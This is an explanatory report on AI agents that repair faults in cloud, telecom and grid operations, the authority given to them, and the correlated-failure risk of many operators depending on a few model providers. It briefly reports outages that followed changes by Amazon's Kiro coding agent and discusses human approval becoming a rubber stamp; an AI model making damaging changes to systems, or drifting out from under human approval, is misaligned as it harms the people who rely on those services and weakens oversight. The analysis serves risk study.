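# AI agents in critical infrastructure operations: the risk of depending on a few model providers

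## AI agents in infrastructure operations and the companies that supply them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. Power, water, telecoms and transport are the usual examples, and the large computing services that all of them now rent also qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* uses a similar definition from the US Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which applies to systems "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy or public health. An operator is the organisation that runs such a system day to day, such as a regional grid company or a mobile phone carrier.

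Much of an operator's daily work is finding and fixing what has broken. In 2025 and 2026, some operators began giving part of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as commands to a server or a network. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Few operators could train one themselves, so they depend on model providers, companies that train AI models or serve them to customers over the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the providers mentioned most often.

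If many operators rely on the same provider, a problem there could affect all of them. How much this matters today depends on what the agents can already do and whose models they use.

A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand is not an agent, even if it relies heavily on machine learning, because someone else decides what to do with the forecast. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted after a 2024 workshop that operators had used such predictive tools for years. Agents were only beginning to appear at the time, and CSET advised caution before using the newer technology for mission-critical tasks.

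### One fault, from alarm to repair

Azure SRE Agent is a product for customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out computers over the internet. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Microsoft gives the example of the agent dealing with a fault in the middle of the night.

At 3:47 a.m., a monitoring service raises an alarm because a web service is running short of memory. The agent acknowledges the alarm and queries the web service's records, which show memory use at 94% after a two-hour climb. It checks for a recent code release, the usual cause, and finds none. It searches its notes on past incidents and finds that a restart fixed a similar fault in January. It posts this evidence and proposes restarting the web service. An engineer presses a button to approve. The agent issues the restart command, confirms that memory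 use has fallen to 42%, and marks the incident as resolved. A log records the command, the reason for it and the result.

The diagnosis in this example is rather thin because it doesn't explain why the memory filled up, and the service may well run short of memory again next week. But the repair restored the service, and many repairs people make at four in the morning are similar.

An ordinary script could also restart a service whenever memory passes some limit, but it would run the same command every time. The agent's model chooses a command based on the evidence, so the same symptom might lead to a restart one night and a move to a larger machine another. Operators are paying for that flexibility, but it also makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict and makes the repair depend on the model. Without the model, the agent still has its records, commands and permissions, but it can't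 choose which command to run.

### Advice, approval and acting alone

Agents can have three degrees of authority. An agent can advise only, reading records and recommending a fix that a person carries out. It can act after a person approves, as with the engineer's click in that example, or it can act alone and report afterwards. The 2025 preview of Microsoft's agent had three similar modes, called read-only, review and autonomous.

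In Microsoft's design, permissions determine what the agent can reach, and the mode determines whether it needs approval before acting. A new agent has read-only permission, so it cannot change anything until the customer grants it more. The agent does not run delete commands in any mode.

Microsoft recommends review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, and autonomous mode for test environments and trusted routine tasks. But the same documentation lists autonomous as the default for an incident response plan, the setting that governs what the agent does when an alarm arrives. An operator of critical infrastructure who grants write permission and keeps that default therefore runs the agent in autonomous mode where Microsoft recommends review mode. In review mode, the agent needs approval to run commands that change Azure infrastructure, but it can still send emails and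 post messages without approval.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has been more restrictive with its competing product, AWS DevOps Agent. For the first months after its general release, the only changes the agent could make were opening tickets and support cases. According to AWS's *What's new* log, the agent gained the ability to modify customers' systems on August 25, 2026, but customers must turn this on.

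Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new capability three days later and described the layers of control around it. The customer first creates a role that limits what the agent can ever do. AWS's ready-made version of this role allows almost everything except changes to identities and credentials. Within that limit, the agent must still ask a person to approve each change, and approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resource. AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent cannot perform anything outside it, even if the role allows the operation and a person approves it.

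In the first test scenario, Takayama deleted a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and drew up a repair plan, but the system blocked the command to restore the rule because it was not on AWS's list. In the second scenario, a network route was broken. The agent asked for approval and added the missing route, and the application recovered. AWS's list protects customers from many bad commands, but it also means that one company decides which repairs every customer's agent can make.

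Operators are likely to give an agent more authority over time. Microsoft suggests that customers watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the fixes they consistently approve to autonomous mode. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), an executive at the French carrier Orange described a similar path, in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across the whole network. Approval can also become a formality without anyone changing a setting. A tired engineer who has approved forty correct restarts will probably not read the forty-first proposal closely. It would help to know how often engineers press "Deny". Full autonomy has had problems too. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) cites a Financial Times account of outages that followed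 changes by Amazon's Kiro coding agent.

### Computers that keep records and computers that move things

An operator has two broad kinds of computer system. Office and cloud systems, usually called information technology, handle billing, customer accounts, websites, maps of the network and the records that engineers search when something fails. Control systems, usually called operational technology, run physical equipment, for example by opening a circuit breaker, starting a pump or changing the output of a turbine.

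A mistake in operating physical equipment can do much more harm than one in running a web service. According to Microsoft's documentation, restarting a web service causes perhaps 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. If the restart was the wrong remedy, staff can try another. A wrongly opened breaker can black out a district and push its load onto neighbouring lines, and a wrongly set pump can damage pipes that take weeks to replace. Control systems also work to tight timing, and their designers want the same input to give the same output every time, which language models are not built to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites a warning from US Energy Department researchers that such models can give varying, partly random outputs unless users take steps to prevent it.

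Telephone networks fall in between. They are largely software, but changing a setting on a radio mast can affect whether people nearby can make a call.

### Cloud operations

The strongest evidence that AI agents are being used in infrastructure operations comes from cloud companies. These companies sell agents to customers, but they are also infrastructure operators, since hospitals, banks and utilities run their systems on the companies' servers.

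Microsoft uses Azure SRE Agent on its own services. When it put the product on general sale in March 2026, Microsoft reported more than 1,300 agents in use internally, over 35,000 incidents mitigated and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved each month. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reported that by August the agent covered over 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without a human. These are a vendor's figures about its own product. The more than fortyfold rise in incidents over five months may overstate the growth, because the earlier figure counts incidents mitigated and the later one counts incidents processed, which could include any alarm the agent looked at. "Up to 50%" may describe all the services together or only the best of them. The figures also don't show how many of the automatic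 fixes were wrong, or how many were restarts that a script could have done.

Microsoft reports that agents act on their own, at scale, inside one of the clouds that other operators depend on. Even treated with strong skepticism, the claim is important because no other publicly documented deployment gives agents so much authority over systems that affect so many people.

Azure SRE Agent ran only on OpenAI's models until April 2026, when *Azure SRE Agent now supports multiple model providers, including Anthropic Claude* (dchelupati, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, announced that customers could choose Anthropic's Claude instead. Microsoft now lists Anthropic as the default in most of the world. OpenAI remains the default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), where rules on the location of data matter more, and it is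 the only option in Microsoft's government clouds. For operators that keep the default setting, the model provider therefore depends on their location.

AWS put its DevOps Agent on general sale on March 31, 2026. It reported that repair times for trial customers had fallen by up to 75% and that the agent had identified the correct root cause 94% of the time. The trade press repeated these figures without adding new measurements, though InfoQ (2026) quotes a commentator who finds them compelling. Individual cases are easier to judge. Western Governors University, an online university, resolved one disruption in 28 minutes, and its staff estimated that this would have taken two hours without the agent. The 77% improvement therefore compares a measured time with an estimate. Another customer, in a testimonial published by AWS, reports an average repair time of 9.07 hours before the agent and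 3.25 hours after. This comparison is better because both numbers are averages over real incidents. However, the customer connected its logs and ticket systems to the agent in the same project, so some of the gain may come from having that information in one place.

Most of the customers in AWS's announcement, such as a restaurant-booking platform and a note-taking app, do not operate critical infrastructure. The exception is T-Mobile US, a carrier with over 140 million subscribers, which helped AWS design the product and used it to trace the causes of faults. A T-Mobile executive described this as a pilot. The agent could only advise at that time because it could not yet make changes.

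AWS does not name the model in its security documentation, but it states that the agent uses models with "AI Safety Level 3" protections. That label comes from Anthropic's safety policy, so the model is probably a version of Claude. Customers can choose a "Smart", "Balanced" or "Fast" tier for their chats with the agent, which affects quality and speed but does not identify the provider.

Both products now work outside their makers' own clouds. AWS's agent can investigate faults in Azure and in a customer's own data centers. In November 2026, Microsoft announced on its *azure sre agent* blog that its agent had built-in connections to AWS and Google Cloud. An operator that spreads its systems over two clouds, partly for safety, may end up with one agent looking after both.

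### Telephone networks

Carriers talk about more autonomy than they use in practice. Google Cloud, which sells to them, describes the industry's goal as "Level 4 to 5 autonomy", meaning a network that finds, diagnoses and fixes its own problems with no human involved. IEEE ComSoc's *AI-RAN and Agentic AI get real* (2026) called June 2026 the tipping point at which AI-driven automation moved from pilots into production, with some deployments covering tens of thousands of sites. Five months later, Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) was more cautious, reporting that agents analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, while letting them carry out decisions without people remains a longer-term ambition. Both accounts can be right, because an agent used in production may only give recommendations.

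Nokia, which sells network equipment and the software that manages it, introduced six agents in June 2026 that run on Google's Gemini models. Fierce Network's *Nokia, Google Cloud unleash Gemini-powered AI agents to fix telco network headaches* (2026) reports that one agent directs the others and another sorts incoming events. TeckNexus, a telecoms publication, says the design has a human review the agents' recommendations before anything happens, although a Nokia executive told Fierce Network that networks could now sort out their own issues and "probably fix those issues very, very rapidly," which suggests the agents act alone.

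Capacity reports that, according to Google, Nokia's agents could cut the time to solve network problems by 50 to 80% in some cases. TeckNexus' *AI Agents Solved Telecom's Automation Problem* presents the same range as early results rather than a forecast. The forecast is safer to rely on, but it comes from Google, which supplies the model.

The German carrier Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud developed an agent named RAN Guardian for the carrier's radio access network, the masts and equipment that connect phones. The agent runs on Gemini 2.0, and TelecomTalk's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate on Agentic AI for Autonomous Networks* describes it as autonomously monitoring performance, detecting problems and applying corrective actions. This is the clearest public claim that a language-model agent changes a national telephone network by itself, but it comes from a partnership announcement.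 The better reliability and lower costs that the partners promise are still aims, and the word "autonomously" doesn't make clear which corrections, if any, need an engineer's approval.

### Power grids

Many reports describe AI on the grid, but most concern planning. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection, the process of deciding whether and how a new power plant or data centre can join the grid. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* covers similar work at PJM, another large American grid operator, and at the utility Duke Energy. A mistake in an interconnection study is expensive, but engineers have months to catch it before it could affect any equipment on the grid.

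Other projects are closer to the control room, including tools funded by the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission to help manage grid operations and support control-room staff in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Such support is advice, and funding a tool does not mean it is in use. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) presents the view of Mark Robens of Siemens Energy that AI in power plants depends on trusted control systems, cybersecurity and connected operating data. Siemens Energy sells control systems, so Robens has an interest in that view, but it also fits the way engineers have long treated new software in plants.

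There is almost no public evidence that a language model directly commands breakers, valves or turbines at a working utility, or of any measured benefit from such use. This is only weak evidence that no utility does it, because utilities have good security reasons not to advertise how their control rooms work. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but they are presumably including older forecasting and fault-detection tools. Regulators have started to examine how utilities use AI, and New York has audited its utilities and found risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

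A utility can depend on an AI model without letting one control its physical equipment. Its engineers search logs on cloud servers, its crews use mobile phones in the field, and its control centres exchange data over rented lines. If AI agents maintain those servers, phones and lines, the utility depends indirectly on the agents' models, whatever its own AI policy.

### Why operators want agents

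Vendors and customers both give speed as their first reason for using agents. Microsoft says an engineer may need five minutes to find a fault and another ten to click through the screens that fix it. AWS's customers complain more about finding the fault, because the evidence is spread across half a dozen monitoring tools and only a few senior people know how to read it together. The restaurant platform Zenchef used AWS's agent during a company event, when almost no engineers were free, and had an answer in 20 to 30 minutes.

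Lower costs are another motive for adopting agents. Nokia expects its agents to reduce carriers' running costs, though Fierce Network adds that those costs will not disappear. Staffing may be the stronger motive for small operators. TeckNexus describes smaller networks run by generalists who face more alarms than they can read and have no dedicated operations centre. CSET's workshop found that across infrastructure as a whole, some operators have money, data and specialists, while others have very little of any of them. Without a shared agent, a small water company may have nobody watching its systems overnight, and any argument against depending on a few providers has to account for that.

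The doubts Pearce reports from telecoms are mainly about whether a carrier can show afterwards what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits, and less about whether agents can find faults. TM Forum, the industry's association, is working on ways to provide this proof.

### The layers of supply

Each of these agents depends on several layers of suppliers. The agent software connects to the alarms, holds the permissions, issues the commands and sends text to a model. A cloud company runs the model on machines with specialised chips. Internet carriers and content delivery companies, which route and filter traffic, carry the text between the software and the model. A failure at any layer can stop the agent.

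Americans for Responsible Innovation write that "only a handful of providers build the foundation models" on which other sectors depend. The other layers are also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. How the models reach operators is harder to describe, because an operator's traffic may pass through several companies it has never heard of.

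Even precise market shares would be of limited use, because they measure spending on clouds or AI across the whole economy. The risk depends on the fraction of infrastructure operators whose repairs would stop or go wrong if one particular supplier's service did, and nobody seems to publish that figure. The best substitute is to look at agents whose makers have disclosed something about the models or clouds they run on.

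| Agent | Maker | Cloud that serves the model | Model provider | Most authority on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | AWS | AWS | Unnamed, probably Anthropic | Acts after approval |
| Azure SRE Agent | Microsoft | Azure, for OpenAI's models | Anthropic or OpenAI, by region and choice | Acts alone |
| Nokia's six agents | Nokia, with Google Cloud | Google Cloud | Google | Acts after approval |
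| RAN Guardian | Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud | Google Cloud | Google | Acts alone, in the partners' description |

Four products are too few to estimate market share, and a list like this is most likely to include large, well-publicised partnerships. It would miss a carrier that runs an open model on its own computers without publicising it. Even so, the four products suggest that the supply of models may be concentrated. Amazon and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, but in most of the world their agents probably run by default on models from the same company. An operator that bought one as a backup for the other could believe it had two independent suppliers when both agents relied on the same model provider. In the telecoms cases, Google supplies both the model and the cloud.

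Operators also only partly control where their requests are processed. AWS normally processes a request within the customer's own part of the world, but for customers in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo it may send the request to any of its regions. A carrier in Mumbai could therefore have an agent that depends on a data centre on another continent.

Some of this dependence is easy to undo. Outside the government clouds, an Azure customer can change model provider on a settings page, but changing the agent itself is much harder. AWS's agent builds a map of the customer's systems and keeps notes on past incidents, and it uses roles and connections that someone set up individually. Little of that would carry over to a competitor's product. IEEE ComSoc is referring to this kind of lock-in when it argues that carriers' main question is now how to adopt AI automation without becoming captive to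 one vendor, rather than whether to adopt it.

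## How a shared cause makes many operators fail together

Power companies, phone carriers and water utilities all have failures, and a country copes because these usually happen at different times. A supplier that many operators share can make them fail at the same time. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed, because one cause could disable a reactor's safety pump and its backup at once. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Most of the arithmetic also applies to AI agents, but there is very little data to use in it.

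### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure disables much of a system, not just one part of it. A fire in one substation may cut power to a town while the rest of the national grid keeps running. The failure is systemic if so many power stations disconnect that the whole grid collapses. The term comes mainly from the study of banking crises. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites a well-known definition from that field, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". This definition covers the extent of a failure but not its cause.

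Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two transformers are each out of service on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be out on 0.01 × 0.01 of days, which is one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the grid company's records show both out once a year, the failures are correlated. A run of lightning storms could cause this, and so could one transformer overloading the other, so the records alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

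A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail from one shared cause. In February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at power plants across Texas, and many stopped within the same few days. The cold reached each plant directly, so the failures did not have to spread from one plant to another.

In a cascade, one unit's failure overloads or disables the next. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off. Their load moved to other lines, which also switched off, and by late afternoon about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

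Some events are both common-cause failures and cascades. In Texas, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to other power plants, so a common-cause failure set off a small cascade. Engineers still distinguish the two. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* cites a 1980 definition that counts only "first-in-line" failures, which excludes cascades. The remedies also differ. Spare capacity, or switches that disconnect a failing region, can stop a cascade but do little against a cause that reaches every unit separately. Making the units different from one another helps more against that kind of cause.

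Common-cause failures can occur at different times. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room, where the humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly cause a bad repair in one network in March and in another in June. Operators could handle these failures one at a time and might never notice the shared cause.

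### What a supplier has to share

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several units. Coupling factors are similarities between the units, such as having the same software, procedures, location or maintenance staff. An AI agent that repairs faults for forty operators arguably combines several of these, because it is software, does the work of a maintenance crew, and follows much the same procedures everywhere.

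A shared model provider can make many operators fail together in four ways. In a loss of service, the model stops responding and no agent that depends on it can choose a command. In a shared error, the model misdiagnoses the same unusual fault wherever it occurs. In simultaneous action, many agents do the same thing at once, which can cause harm even when each agent's choice is sensible by itself, for example if every agent moves its traffic to the same backup route. In a compromise, an attacker who controls the provider or its model can reach every operator the provider serves.

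Market share is a poor guide to the risk of correlated failure, because concentration alone is not enough to cause it. A single company could make every power transformer in a country, and the transformers would still mostly wear out in different years. Similarly, a provider that served 90% of operators could run their agents at separate sites and release each change to a few customers first. If operators could also manage without their agents for a day, the provider's failures might rarely disable many of them together.

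Operators can fail together even if they don't share a model provider. Ten operators could buy agents from ten companies that all rent the same cloud. Even if the clouds and models were all separate, the models may have learned from similar data by similar methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how systems "notionally built on different AI models" can share blind spots and so still form a monoculture, a population in which most members are effectively the same. Experiments have found that different models make the same mistakes more often than would be expected by chance.

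### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

*The AI resilience challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on November 23, 2026, draws a similar distinction. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the report's two ways that AI problems spread between firms. Concentration arises when organisations rely on common providers, models or infrastructure, so one disruption reaches many of them. Correlation arises when apparently separate systems share data, design or decision logic and go wrong in similar ways, even with no common provider and no outage.

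An outage is obvious, but an error shared by many companies may look like a series of unrelated mistakes until complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits start to form a pattern. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers can miss these links.

The report's evidence is expert opinion, drawn from interviews that the St. Gallen researchers held with 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, between July and September 2026. According to Business Quarter, the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, and Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) says its framework gives no probabilities of failure. The report is useful for naming the mechanisms, but it can't show that either is common.

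Insurers have good reason to consider this carefully, because premiums from twenty customers can pay for one or two claims in a bad year, but probably not for twenty on the same day. The report therefore treats insurability as a test of whether a risk is still manageable, with rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as possible warning signs. Those signs were faint in the summer of 2026. Cueto cites Reuters reporting from August that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions.

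The report also sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The first zone covers limited, understandable losses; the second, identifiable causes that hit many companies at once; the third, errors with unclear liability; and the fourth, systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance. A provider outage seems to belong in the second zone. A mistake that several models share could fall into the third or fourth, depending on how far it spreads.

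### Academic classifications

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels of systemic risk from AI. Single-model risk comes from wide adoption of one model or platform, including across critical infrastructure, and multi-model risk comes from several models failing together. These two levels closely match Zurich's concentration and correlation. The other two concern AI inside large online platforms and inside institutions such as courts, police forces and banks, and are less relevant to keeping a grid running.

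Earlier definitions of systemic risk provide four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether complex connections make it hard to predict. A provider outage could easily cause large-scale harm that is reversible. The second criterion is the hardest to judge for infrastructure, because it depends on whether twenty failures on one day do more damage than twenty spread over a year.

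Hacker and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A smaller model embedded in critical infrastructure could fall outside that definition. The criticism seems right for operators, since a small model that diagnoses faults for every water company in a country could matter more to them than a powerful one that none of them uses.

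*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which groups of agents can fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents with similar models share weaknesses. Others include cascades of unreliable output and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors. The analysis assumes that a single organisation controls every agent and can test them together. Nobody has that control over the agents of forty separate utilities, so the same failures would be harder to find.

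### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared cause matters. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* splits a component's failures into a fraction that comes from common causes and a remainder that arises at random in that component alone. Engineers write the fraction as the Greek letter beta. With c for this common-cause share, n units that each fail with probability p will all fail together with a probability of about

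cp + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs and disables every unit. The second is the chance that all n units fail independently.

If ten units each fail on 1% of days and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, then n = 10, p = 0.01 and c = 0.1. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second, 0.009¹⁰, is negligible. All ten therefore fail together about once every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. If the failures were fully independent, the daily probability would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the expected wait would be about twenty million times the age of the universe.

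Adding more backups hardly helps once an operator has two units. The chance that both fail is about 0.00108, and the chance that all fail with ten units is 0.001, so the eight extra units remove less than a tenth of the risk. Halving c, the share of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, lowers the chance to about 0.0006 with only two units. An operator would therefore do better to make its second system different from the first than to buy a third copy.

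The model assumes that either one unit fails alone or the whole group fails, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. This is crude because real shared causes often disable only some units, as when a provider loses one region and keeps the rest. Suppose the shared cause struck twice as often but had an independent 50% chance of disabling each unit. Each unit would fail almost as often as before, but all ten would fail together on about two days in a million instead of one in a thousand. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two failures, three failures and so on, but they need more data.

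The value of c is a larger problem, because there seems to be no published estimate for operators that share an AI model. For industrial safety equipment, engineers estimate c with checklists about design and maintenance, and values of 1 to 10% are typical for sensors and valves. The c of 0.1 used here illustrates how strongly a modest shared cause affects the result and is not a forecast for AI agents.

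### When a more reliable supplier does more harm

In the beta-factor example, sharing only adds risk. In practice, operators choose a large provider partly because it fails less often than anything they could run themselves, and a fair comparison has to include that lower failure rate.

Suppose twenty operators each run their own agent, and each agent fails independently on 1% of days. Now suppose they all share one provider instead, which fails on only 0.2% of days but takes down all twenty agents when it does. We can compare the harm under two assumptions, first that it is proportional to the number of operators that fail on a day, and then that it grows with the square of that number.

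| | Twenty separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given operator fails on a given day | 1% | 0.2% |
| Days a year with any failure | about 66 | about 0.7 |
| Expected failures per day | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Expected square of the number failing | 0.238 | 0.8 |

The shared provider cuts expected failures by four-fifths, so every operator should switch to it if harm is proportional to the number that fail. But if harm grows with the square of that number, a day with twenty failures counts 400 times as much as a day with one, and the shared provider's expected harm is 0.002 × 400 = 0.8. For the separate systems, expected harm is the variance in the number of failures, 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.198, plus the square of the average number, 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.238. The shared provider is then more than three times as harmful, even though each operator fails less often.

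The provider would break even if it failed on 0.238 ÷ 400 of days, or about 0.06%. It would have to be about 17 times as reliable as one of the separate systems, but it is only five times as reliable.

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) describes a similar pattern inside companies whose staff defer to one model. Their losses are low in normal times and high in a crisis, so almost no quarter has losses near the average. The shared provider's average of 0.04 failures a day is equally misleading, because every day has either zero failures or twenty.

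The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that harm grows with the square of the number of operators that fail together. If it grew with the power 1.5 instead, the shared provider would cause slightly less expected harm, 0.18 against 0.22. The two arrangements are equal at a power of a little under 1.6. The second assumption is that the twenty separate systems fail independently. If a tenth of their failures came from a common cause, as in the beta-factor example, their expected harm under the square rule would rise from 0.238 to about 0.61, and the shared provider would need to be only about six and a half times as reliable to break even. At a common-cause share of about 15%, the two arrangements do equal harm, and above that the shared provider does less, so the case against sharing is weakest where the separate systems are already much alike.

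### When harm grows faster than the number failing

Harm grows faster than the number of failures when operators depend on each other for help. American power companies lend each other repair crews after storms. If only one company loses its lines, its neighbours can send crews, but if they all lose lines at once, each keeps its crews at home. Similarly, a region may have enough spare generating capacity or mobile generators to cover two or three failures but not a fourth.

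Suppose the twenty operators in the example could absorb three failures on the same day without serious harm. With separate systems, four or more would fail on the same day about once in 64 years. With a shared provider, every provider failure would exceed that limit, which would happen about once in 500 days.

When repair specialists are scarce, losses can follow something close to the square rule. Suppose twenty operators fail together and one team can repair one operator a day. The first operator is out of service for one day, the second for two and the last for twenty. Together they lose 210 days of service, compared with 20 if the failures had been spread out enough for the team to start on each one immediately.

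But one repair may fix a shared failure for every operator. When a model provider restores its service, all its customers get it back at once, and none has to wait in a queue. The square rule is therefore too pessimistic for a short outage. It fits better if the agents have already made the same bad change in twenty networks, because someone then has to undo the damage in each one.

Harm stays roughly proportional to the number of operators that fail if they serve different people, don't help each other and draw on no common reserve. It can also grow more slowly. For example, a household that has already lost its electricity loses less when its broadband fails than it would on another day. Twenty agents can also stop at once with little effect on the public if nothing breaks while the provider is down, or if engineers can make the repairs by hand.

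### The N-1 rule

Grid operators guard against ordinary failures with the N-1 rule. A grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, must be able to keep running after the loss of any one of them. If three lines into a city can each carry 500 megawatts, the rule limits their combined load to 1,000, so that two lines can carry everything if the third fails. After a loss, the operator rearranges the grid, often within about half an hour, so that it can survive another.

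This works well against independent failures. If each of the three lines fails at random once a year, a second failure will follow within half an hour of a first only about once in 2,900 years. But if a tenth of each line's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they will all fail together once in ten years, and the spare 500 megawatts will be no help because no line is left to carry them.

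Grid planners know that a shared cause can disable several lines at once, and some grid rules make them study the loss of two circuits that hang from the same towers. They can see shared towers on a map, but they are much less likely to see that the software for maintaining three lines depends on one AI model, especially if the lines belong to different companies whose agents have different brand names.

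An operator can extend the rule to its suppliers by asking whether it could get through the loss of any one model provider. Cueto reports that the insurer Zurich similarly recommends that organisations map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers and test whether they can keep critical activities running during a disruption. Each operator can run that test alone, but twenty utilities could all pass it and still fail together if each plans to borrow engineers from the other nineteen.

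## The monoculture argument in computer security and the case against it

Computer security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is dangerous for most computers to run the same software. They call this a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Their usual example is the Irish potato famine of the 1840s. The original dispute was about Microsoft Windows, but much of it applies to any product that most operators use, including an AI model.

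### The 2003 argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that the dominance of Windows endangered the infrastructure of every country that relied on it. The seven authors were security specialists. Their publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had argued against Microsoft during the US antitrust case, but it stated that they had reached their conclusions independently. Their argument has five premises:

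1. Most computers run the same software.
2. That software has flaws that its makers and users don't know about.
3. A flaw in one computer is a flaw in all of them.
4. One attack can therefore reach all of them.
5. A greater variety of software would reduce the total harm at an acceptable cost.

They concluded that governments should end the monoculture, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted regulators to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, because customers who depended on Office could not easily leave Windows.

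The argument was mainly about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Geer explained the worry in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a short exchange in a security magazine. Owners of unique and essential targets, such as an airport's radar or the system that moves money between American banks, can protect them by paying for layers of defence and spare equipment. Worms are different because each infected machine attacks others, as in an epidemic, and they spread most easily when all the machines are alike. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw, and most computer owners are not experts and don't want to be.

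### Market share and hidden flaws

The figures behind the first premise were hard to dispute. Geer and colleagues cited estimates that Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002 and was used by more than 97% of people online.

Few people would deny that Windows had undiscovered flaws. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five flaws. But the paper also argued that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors, on the grounds that Microsoft's systems contained four to six times as much code and that complexity grows with roughly the square of the amount of code. This estimate comes from a rule of thumb, not a count of actual flaws. The monoculture argument doesn't need it, because if everyone runs the same software, even a rare flaw in excellent software exposes them all.

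### How alike the machines are

By 2010, Schneier, one of the seven authors, had doubts about the other premises. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still considered monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the group's analysis.

One objection to the monoculture argument is that a flaw in one computer is not always a flaw in all, because two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. Schneier points out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have reached, or about 1% at most.

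Storm is a favorable example for this side of the argument because it spread largely by email and needed someone to open an attachment. The low figure therefore partly reflects how many people were careful. The Slammer worm of January 2003 needed no human help and reached most of the vulnerable servers on the internet in about ten minutes. Ordinary differences between machines give much less protection against an attack that needs only a component they share.

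Slammer also shows why a known flaw can stay dangerous. Microsoft had released a patch, a small correction to the software, six months before the worm appeared. Geer and colleagues say that many people don't install patches promptly because they don't understand them, while operators of critical infrastructure delay because they can't risk a patch breaking something. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, about one a week, and few operators could have tested them all.

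A monoculture also has an advantage in defence. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that many copies of one program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks. When one copy detects a flaw or an attack, it alerts the others, and the warning is relevant to all of them because they are alike. But the warning has to reach the other copies before the attack does, and the Slammer worm would have left only minutes for that.

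### The cost of variety

Dave Aucsmith, then at Microsoft, replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. A company with several operating systems has to buy, run and maintain them all, and it may have to write several versions of its own programs. He made a comparison with airlines, which standardise their fleets because that is cheaper, instead of buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

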